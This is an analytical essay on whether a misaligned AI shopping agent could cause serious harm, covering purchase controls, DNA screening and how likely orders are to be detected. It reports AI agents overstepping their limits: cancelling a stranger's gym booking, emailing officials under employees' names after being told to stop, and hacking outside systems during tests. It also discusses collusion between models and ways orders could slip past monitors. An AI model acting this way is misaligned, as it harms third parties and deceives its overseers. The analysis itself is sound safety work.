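Lin and colleagues built a prototype and ran its blockchain part on a test network. Registering an agent used about 508,000 units of gas, the measure of computing work that Ethereum users pay for, and registering a user took about 390,000. Checking a proof took milliseconds. The prototype shows that the scheme can run, but a shop would need a good reason to adopt such a complex system for grocery orders.

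The scheme would do little to stop a misaligned agent. The language model usually runs on a company's servers, outside the registered program. *Binding Agent ID* can prove that a reply came from that company and that the program acted on it correctly, but not that the reply served the user. If the model were misaligned, the right person could activate the right program, and the agent could pass every check and still make a purchase the user would never have wanted. The user would then be liable for the choices of a model they could not inspect.

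*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes a related design for cryptocurrency payments. The user signs a credential that names the agent and states what it may do, such as spend a certain amount each day on cloud computing. The user can revoke the credential later. A thief who stole the agent's key would still need the user's authority. Acharya supports the design by reasoning through possible attacks and doesn't report a trial with real payments. He also acknowledges that an agent could do something undesirable within its permitted scope.

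The card networks' schemes are simpler and already handle real payments. Mastercard registers agents and issues payment tokens that each work only for a particular agent. In 2025 it said it would open the service to all its American cardholders by that year's holidays. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests using the same web standard as ChatGPT agent, and a shop can check that Visa recognises the agent. Both networks rely on the card issuer to have identified the cardholder. Their schemes mainly defend against impostors by helping a shop tell an approved agent from an unknown program.

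### Alcohol and tobacco

Some goods, most familiarly alcohol, require checks no matter who holds the account. In the American states that allow home delivery of alcohol, the customer typically confirms their age when ordering, and the courier must see identification at the door showing that the recipient is at least 21. Couriers must also refuse anyone who is visibly drunk. In Britain, where the minimum age is 18, many retailers tell drivers to ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25.

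American law is stricter about tobacco. A company that sells cigarettes or vapes online must check the buyer's age against a database before the sale and use a delivery method that requires an adult to sign and show identification.

An agent could put a bottle of wine in the cart and fill in the user's date of birth, but an adult has to pass the identity check at the door. If nobody is home, the courier has to take the wine away, whereas an ordinary parcel could be left. The check only shows the courier that an adult accepted the bottle, not who chose it or what it is for. Legislators wanted to keep alcohol away from children, and the check is well designed for that purpose.

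### Medicines

Two professionals must approve a sale of prescription medicine. A doctor or another authorised prescriber decides whether the patient needs the drug, and a pharmacist checks that the prescription is valid and the dose makes sense. For drugs with a high risk of abuse, an American prescriber must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The pharmacist shares legal responsibility with the prescriber and must not fill a prescription they know has no legitimate medical purpose.

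Online pharmacies can weaken the prescriber's check if the patient only fills in a form. In response, Britain's pharmacy regulator told online pharmacies in February 2025 not to prescribe higher-risk medicines, including those for weight loss, based on a questionnaire alone. The prescriber has to verify the patient's information independently, for example by speaking to the patient or checking medical records.

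An agent could still save a patient some trouble by requesting a repeat prescription. It would again act with the user's standing, but with much less choice than when buying groceries. A supermarket account lets it choose among thousands of products, whereas a prescription names the drug and the amount. If the agent asked for something else, the request would go back to a prescriber.

### Explosives precursors

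An explosives precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses, such as cleaning or gardening, that can also help someone make a bomb. Banning all of them would cause great inconvenience, so EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides them into those that the public generally may not buy above a set concentration and those that anyone may buy but whose sales sellers must monitor.

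Member states may license private buyers for some of the restricted chemicals. The authority must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a safer alternative would do, how the applicant will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A licence can last up to three years. The seller must check the licence and the buyer's identity at each sale.

Business customers don't need a licence, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, details of the business and the intended use of the chemical, and keep this information for 18 months. For a year after verifying a customer, the seller needn't repeat the whole procedure unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones.

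Sellers must also report suspicious transactions involving either group of chemicals within 24 hours. Under the regulation, a transaction may be suspicious if, for example, the customer can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to prove their identity. Online marketplaces must watch for such transactions too. The reports go to a national contact point, which can notice patterns that no single shop would see.

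Of the everyday checks on goods, these best support the claim that people would notice and stop harmful requests. Unlike a courier, the seller has a legal duty to consider what the goods are for. An agent acting for a company would inherit the company's record as a customer, as it does with a bank, but an order that doesn't fit that record should still prompt questions. How well these checks work depends largely on whether the seller can recognise a bad explanation, and a busy shop may be worse at this than a specialist supplier.

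### Synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order. A scientist sends a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and study disease, but someone could also order part of a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the main chokepoint for preventing misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. Synthesis is therefore especially relevant to the objection that software cannot act in the physical world. A program can design a sequence without a body, but a company has to decide whether to make the DNA.

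A careful DNA supplier checks both the order and the customer. Screening software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff ask who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. Many suppliers have done this voluntarily since the late 2000s. They had good reason to, because in 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier without adequate vetting.

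The law was still catching up in late 2026:

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on November 5, 2026, with full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and the suppliers they use | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
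| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | All users and providers operating in the country | None under the guidance |

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three corresponding options: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding and mandatory regulation.

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, federally funded researchers must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. One researcher's violation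 can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong incentive to supervise purchases.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. No supplier handles the order and no courier delivers it, so this is about as close as software currently gets to producing a sensitive material directly, though a person still has to own, load and maintain the machine. The policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under approved conditions.

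Its main weakness is that it applies only to federally funded work, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may well screen everyone, but NTI points out that suppliers with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

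Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap. Unusually, the supporters include companies that would have to comply. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks as endorsing the Senate version. One likely reason is that firms that pay for screening now compete with firms that don't. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

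Under Britain's voluntary guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Customers should also declare any sequence of concern and explain why they need it. In August 2026, Berita Harian reported that Britain planned to tighten controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis to prevent the production of biological weapons (*Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi*).

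National rules can affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. If the United States required screening for its whole market, foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there, and the requirement might reduce risk from about half of global orders. Smaller suppliers might find compliance expensive, but *Closing the implementation gap* explains that an international biosecurity organisation already offers free screening software.

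A certified DNA supplier would turn away a shopping agent that had only a grocery account. An agent working for a laboratory that was already a customer would pass the identity check, but the supplier would still screen the sequence. Screening is much safer than checking identity alone, because a dangerous sequence is equally dangerous whoever orders it. However, screening can miss dangerous sequences that it isn't designed to recognize. Mehta and Hopkins warn that checks based on fixed lists may quickly become obsolete as AI tools generate new sequences, and NTI wants the government to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

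### Purchases that companies forbid

Agent makers set their own limits, some stricter than the law. An adult may legally buy wine or place a bet, but OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT agent should not buy or sell regulated goods or gamble. The agent should also refuse to make transfers between financial accounts.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse such tasks. In the company's tests, ChatGPT agent correctly refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI also blocked the agent from visiting some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity, a more dependable safeguard than training for the sites it covers.

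Like the confirmation tests, the refusal tests are weak evidence about how a misaligned agent would behave, because a user made each forbidden request. Training a model to refuse when a user asks it to place a bet gives some reason to expect that it won't place one unprompted, but these tests don't measure that.

Payment companies restrict goods mostly by limiting which businesses they serve. Stripe publishes a list of businesses that it prohibits or that need its approval first, including sellers of weapons and explosives. PayPal prohibits payments for illegal drugs and for guns and ammunition, and requires businesses to get approval before accepting payments for alcohol or prescription medicines. These rules keep an agent from paying certain shops, regardless of its goal.

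Payment controls are much less useful inside an ordinary shop. A payment company typically sees the name of the business, its category and the total, but often not the individual items. A supermarket that sells both wine and washing powder is categorised as a supermarket whichever one the customer buys. Controlling which items are bought requires seeing them, and usually only the shop, the agent's developer and the user can.

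### Dangerous goods and dangerous uses

The checks become more searching as the goods become more dangerous. A courier who delivers wine needs to know only the recipient's age, a seller of precursors has to consider what the buyer will do with them, and a DNA company examines the product itself. But the legal force behind the checks doesn't rise in the same way. In late 2026 a British courier who handed a bottle of whisky to a child could be committing an offence, while a court could not punish a British company that sold DNA just for ignoring the screening guidance.

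Mail-order DNA is less regulated than alcohol because it is only a few decades old, while alcohol laws have accumulated over centuries. Legislators are now writing laws for DNA sales, and they know what to control because everyone involved can agree on roughly which sequences are dangerous.

Goods that become harmful only through use are much harder to control. Someone can use a ladder to clean the gutters or to reach a neighbour's bedroom window, and the hardware shop would see the same purchase. No licence or list could separate the two uses. Asking every customer to explain every purchase, as sellers of precursors must do for some sales, would be intolerable for customers and would produce mostly useless answers.

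Ordinary goods can be used to threaten people. In 2025, American judges and members of their families received pizzas at home that they had not ordered. Some came in the name of Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas. A gunman had killed him at the family's front door in 2020. The food was harmless, and presumably so were the couriers, but the senders wanted the judges to understand that somebody knew where they lived. No restriction on goods would have caught those orders, because the threat was in the name and the address.

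Restricted goods are therefore a poor measure of what an agent could do with a delivery account. The rules make the most dangerous materials much harder to obtain, whether the customer is a person, a company or a program. But anyone who can pay can buy nearly everything else in a shop.

### Skill, space and labour

Someone who doubts that AI could do much physical harm can reasonably reply that if goods are harmless until someone uses them, an agent still needs people to use them. The pizza deliveries needed no further work because their whole purpose was intimidation, but they could do little beyond that. To cause mass casualties with ordinary goods, an agent would need people with the right skills, somewhere for them to work and enough time for them to finish.

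Each of these exposes the plan to more people. A workshop has a landlord and probably neighbours. Skilled workers, like the mechanic with the forty parts, can see what they are making. Even restricted materials seldom cause harm by themselves. A tube of synthetic DNA can't infect anyone, and turning genetic material into a working virus takes a suitable laboratory and considerable practical experience.

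Skill is probably the barrier that AI could lower most. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it applied its stricter safeguards for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Models have improved a great deal since then. But written advice is of limited help with work that requires hands-on practice, and it doesn't provide the room or the equipment.

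Automated laboratories could lower the other barriers, because they carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Mehta and Hopkins think the growth of these laboratories, together with that of AI agents, compounds the risk from AI in biology. Such a laboratory could do far more for an agent than a courier could, since it would provide the space, the equipment and most of the labour, and its customers would never have to hire a technician. But it would also be a single business that could check who its customers were and what they wanted to make, much as DNA suppliers do, and it would be far more likely than a courier to ask about an order.

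## Whether a misaligned agent could use these channels at scale

An approval screen, a wary courier or a seller's question can each stop some orders. A misaligned agent that wanted to do serious harm by shopping would have to get past such obstacles again and again. The argument that it could do so has five premises:

1. An agent would act against its user's wishes.
2. It would have money.
3. It would hold accounts that let it spend the money.
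4. Nobody would stop its orders.
5. The purchases would add up to serious harm.

All five conditions have to be true of the same agent at the same time, so the argument is harder to establish than the list suggests. So far the evidence comes from very different systems, including an assistant that booked one man's gym classes and an agent that runs a café in Stockholm.

### Acting against the user's wishes

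On August 10, 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system. The user, whom the report calls Andrew, was reportedly running OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model and had asked it to book his morning classes. The agent found a way to reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him from fourth to first on the waiting list for a class later that week.

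As a test, the agent cancelled the place of the first person on the gym's waiting list. The gym's software didn't check whether the agent was allowed to do this. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) includes the agent's message to Andrew: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." Andrew asked the agent to put the other customer back, and it replied that it couldn't. According to Information Age, he later had the agent email the software company about the flaw.

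Andrew wanted to move up the list, so the agent was pursuing his goal, but he hadn't approved the method. ABC's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, describes the removal as something the agent "was not asked to do". That is a little generous to Andrew, since he couldn't jump to the top of the waiting list without displacing someone. Still, he had asked a question, and the agent responded by acting, much as Operator bought eggs when asked to find them.

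The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, published a notice the next day. ASD (2026) connects the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intent. This fault is milder than having a goal of its own. An agent with this fault might break a shop's rules to get someone's groceries sooner, but it would have no reason to send a parcel to a stranger.

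The story is open to doubt. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment when Engadget published *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The government notice relies on ABC's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. But the flaw is common, and current models are capable of everything the agent reportedly did. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". That allows for exceptions, and across ten million accounts there could be many.

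The AI companies' own disclosures are better documented. That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each reported that their models had hacked into outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. A security executive suggested to Information Age that such disclosures double as marketing. That may be true, although calling a model's behaviour misaligned would be an unusual way to promote it.

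Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, opened the Stockholm café in April 2026 with an agent called Mona in charge. Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. The company told it to stop, but it sent another email under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona may have been disobeying, or it may have lost track of the instruction, since it also forgets what it has already ordered.

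Other incidents look more like plain malfunctions. An OpenClaw agent sent the software engineer Chris Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages (Bloomberg, *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). Summer Yue of Meta could not use her phone to stop her OpenClaw agent as it mass-deleted her inbox, and said she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs, 2026).

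A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the version of the first premise that the argument needs. Agents clearly do things their users don't want, but to buy goods for a harmful purpose, an agent would have to keep that purpose through many separate purchases while appearing to do its job. None of these agents did that. Mona, the gym agent and Anthropic's models were all trying too hard at tasks people had given them. Karnofsky would reply that a patient AI would also look like this until it had a good chance of success. The incidents therefore can't rule out a hidden goal, but they aren't evidence of one either.

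### Spending a user's money and earning its own

A shopping agent can already spend its user's money, within whatever caps and confirmations apply. But money spread across many users' accounts is less useful to a misaligned model than the same amount in one account. If the model misspent $30 from each of a million accounts, it would have bought $30 million worth of goods in a million small orders. To pay for a factory instead, it would first have to pool the money, and banks watch closely for many small payments that converge on one account. Income of its own would be more valuable, because no user would be checking the charges.

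Anthropic and Andon Labs have tested whether an agent can earn money by running a shop. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Almost all of the customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave.

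The agent lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

The second phase used newer models and better tools. By December 2025, the shop rarely made a weekly loss. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as researching a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. The agent still nearly signed a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The agent showed some business sense by earning a profit, but it didn't control the money. It had no access to a payment interface, so a person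 had to approve every purchase.

The newer shops give agents more freedom and have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco. By September, its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A reporter who visited on a sunny afternoon found no other customers.

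Mona began with about $21,000. In its first month the café took in $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of the budget, though Andon Labs hoped that much of this was one-off setup spending (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). By November the café showed little sign of recovery. Most days it had fewer than 10 purchases, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

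Simulations leave out real-world obstacles such as rent and a lack of passers-by. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year while suppliers try to cheat it and deliveries go missing. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000. In an August 2026 test with three competing models, Claude Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition cuts everyone's profits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but neither would fund anything very alarming.

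All this is good evidence that an agent in 2026 would struggle to support itself by running a shop, but much weaker evidence about its ability to earn money in general. A café has to attract customers to one location and use its food before it spoils, whereas selling code requires only an internet connection. Models are also far better at writing code than at ordering stock, so an AI that wanted money would presumably start by selling code. In its account of the first phase, Anthropic warned that people could use profitable agents to finance harmful activities, and that more capable AIs might eventually have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

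### Accounts that let an agent spend

The third premise is probably the easiest to defend, because the user has already passed the identity checks and logged the agent in. If one model powers ten million shopping agents, that model has some access to ten million people's accounts.

Agents can also set up business accounts when a company supports them. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a product that gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking so that other organisations can try the same thing. It began as a research preview with a waiting list.

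In each case, the bank and the wholesalers are dealing with a registered company that has human owners. Andon Labs can cancel Luna's card, just as a Muse user can disconnect a payment method. Mona's emails show that an agent may use a real person's name when convenient, but signing an email as a colleague is much easier than passing a bank's identity check as one. An agent therefore keeps its accounts only as long as the owners allow. That may be a long time if they see nothing wrong, so their control depends largely on whether anyone notices the orders.

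### The chance that nobody notices

The more orders an agent's plan requires, the more likely someone is to discover it. In a simple model, the plan requires *n* orders, and each has a probability *p* of raising suspicion. If the orders are independent, meaning that whether one raises suspicion doesn't change the chance that another will, the probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Nobody has measured *p* for shopping agents, so the values in this table are assumptions.

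| Chance of noticing each order | All 10 pass | All 100 pass | All 1,000 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (*p* = 0.02) | 82% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001) | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 (*p* = 0.0001) | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even inattentive people would probably discover a long plan. If they noticed only one odd order in fifty, the chance that every order had gone unnoticed would fall below half by the 35th. But the result is very sensitive to *p*, the chance that someone notices a given order. A plan of 100 orders would usually fail if *p* were 0.02 and usually succeed if it were 0.001. It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth for an item such as a box of batteries.

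Shops can't just treat more orders as suspicious, because most odd-looking orders are innocent. If DoorDash wrongly flagged one in a thousand of its 9.8 million daily orders, its staff would have to review 9,800 innocent orders every day.

The Stockholm café casts doubt on another of the table's assumptions, that noticing one order is enough to stop the plan. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It later bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas noticed the strange purchases and displayed them to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to an Andon Labs post quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once, which makes it forget earlier orders.

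The baristas' reaction was sensible, since the orders were mistakes. But someone who has laughed at 120 eggs and 3,000 gloves is unlikely to call the police about the next strange delivery. As agents make more harmless mistakes, a harmful order would become harder to notice.

The model can include this by adding *q*, the probability that a person who notices an order does something that stops the plan. The chance that the plan survives is then (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. Suppose people notice one order in 50 but act on only one in 20 of those they notice. A plan of 100 orders would then have a 90% chance of surviving, compared with 13% if people acted on every order they noticed.

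### One model in millions of accounts

The formula also treats the orders as independent, which is a poor assumption here because a type of order that fools one shop's checks will probably fool the next shop's too. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent's orders are of a type nobody ever questions, and otherwise people notice each one with probability 0.04. The average probability is still 0.02, but the chance that all 100 orders pass rises from 13% to about 51%. For any given average, such variation between plans makes complete secrecy more likely.

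A shared model also connects orders, because a fault in a popular model could affect every account that uses it on the same morning. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons, with cascading effects if such agents ran much of the economy. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point, that billions of agents could multiply the consequences of each loophole they learn to exploit.

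A fault repeated across many orders would also be much easier to find. If each affected user had a one in 1,000 chance of complaining, a single bad order would almost certainly go unreported, whereas a million would produce about 1,000 complaints. The developer could then correct or withdraw the model everywhere at once, which no employer can do with human staff. This works only if the complaints reach someone who can see the pattern. If users each complain to a different shop, the shops may refund them all without anyone investigating.

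An agent that misbehaved in only fifty accounts would not cause such a wave of complaints. And nobody can correct every copy of OpenClaw, because its users run it themselves.

Checks can also fail together. If two checks each miss 10% of bad orders, together they will miss only 1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if they have exactly the same weaknesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to make it more disciplined about money. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A company that uses one agent to supervise another would therefore do better to build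 them on different models.

A plan spread across many accounts might also require the agents to cooperate. In the August vending test, three models from different companies emailed each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This is mildly reassuring about conspiracies among rival models, but the test did not include copies of a single model. Copies may not need to negotiate if they tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

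### Fraud detection for agent payments

Payment companies can see patterns that a courier can't, and researchers have started adapting these companies' methods to agents. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) describes one such system. Ogunsusi works on fraud risk at American Express, but tested the system on synthetic transactions with simulated agents, not on the company's customers.

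The system estimates the risk of fraud from how much a customer usually spends, when and with which merchants. It also checks the agent's identity, its spending limit and the kinds of purchase the customer has authorised. It then approves the payment, rejects it or refers it for review.

In the tests it caught every payment outside an agent's authorised scope, and more than 99.7% of cases in which an impostor posed as an approved agent. It caught only 72.27% of compromised agents, which are legitimate agents that someone has manipulated or taken over. A misaligned agent would be more like a compromised agent than an impostor, because its identity and its permission to spend would both be genuine.

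If that 72% applied to each order independently, the chance of ten bad orders all passing would be about three in a million. But the 28% that the system missed probably looked the most like the customer's normal shopping. An agent that placed only orders like these could keep getting them through, however many it placed.

Ogunsusi measured the system's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Data on the customer's habits raised the score from 52.12% to 67.49%, and details about the agent added only two more points. A score below 70% means the system missed a lot of fraud, raised a lot of false alarms, or both. Ogunsusi says the system still needs testing on real purchases by agents.

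A fraud detector learns from transactions that people have labelled fraudulent, usually because money went missing, so even a perfect one would miss some harmful orders. If a misaligned agent paid an honest shop the right price and the user didn't object, nobody would label the payment fraudulent.

### From groceries to serious harm

Whether the purchases could add up to serious harm depends on what counts as serious. A misaligned agent could easily harm particular people. Strangers frightened American judges by sending them pizzas, which cost very little, and a model with access to many accounts could do the same to many more people.

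A misaligned model could also cause disruption with orders that each look ordinary. If ten million agents each added a pack of toilet paper to the week's groceries, no shop worker would have reason to question any of the orders, but the shelves would be empty by the evening. A shortage of a more important product could do real damage. The shortage would be brief, however, because supermarkets count their stock and the developer could correct the model.

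Causing a catastrophe would require much more, and so would keeping an AI running without human help. According to the dependence claim, an AI that no longer needed people would have to replace or control the labour behind chips and electricity, which Cotra put at tens of millions of people. A consumer account would help little with this. An agent could use one to buy a graphics card, but a large data centre needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the manufacturers know who their big customers are. Even a power company may wait years for a large transformer, and then needs a trained crew to install it.

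An agent might hire employees instead of relying on couriers. According to Fortune (2026), Mona posted job advertisements, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and offered them jobs, all without human help. Luna hired two full-time workers for the San Francisco shop. Employees could do considerably more for an agent than couriers, because they come back the next day and can learn a complicated job.

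But both shops depended on their staff in ways that would cause problems for an agent trying to hide its aims. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk named Felix to remove it. Felix sometimes ignored its requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. This dependence does no harm in a gift shop, but maintaining a power station requires many more such judgements, and an agent that makes mistakes like Luna's would have to trust the workers to make all of them.

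Andon Labs is also the legal employer of these workers and guarantees their pay, so they have little reason to wonder who is behind the job. An agent without such a company would have to explain to its workers who was employing them. It would also need the money to pay them. A thousand technicians at $50,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year, and Luna's remaining $60,000 would cover about one technician's annual salary.

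Better models will reduce some of these difficulties. They will make fewer mistakes with coasters, and they may earn far more than a café does. But a model that capable might have little need to shop. The gym agent could get a better place on the waiting list by exploiting a software flaw, so it didn't buy one. An AI that could exploit similar flaws in industrial machinery, as Smith feared, could cause physical damage without an order, a payment or a courier.

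If a misaligned agent did rely on shopping, it would be more likely to be discovered the more orders it placed. If each order had an independent one in 1,000 chance of discovery, the chance that 10,000 orders would all go undetected would be about one in 22,000. The agent could place fewer, larger orders, but a supplier that would never question an order for a box of screws may well want to meet a customer who orders a truckload.
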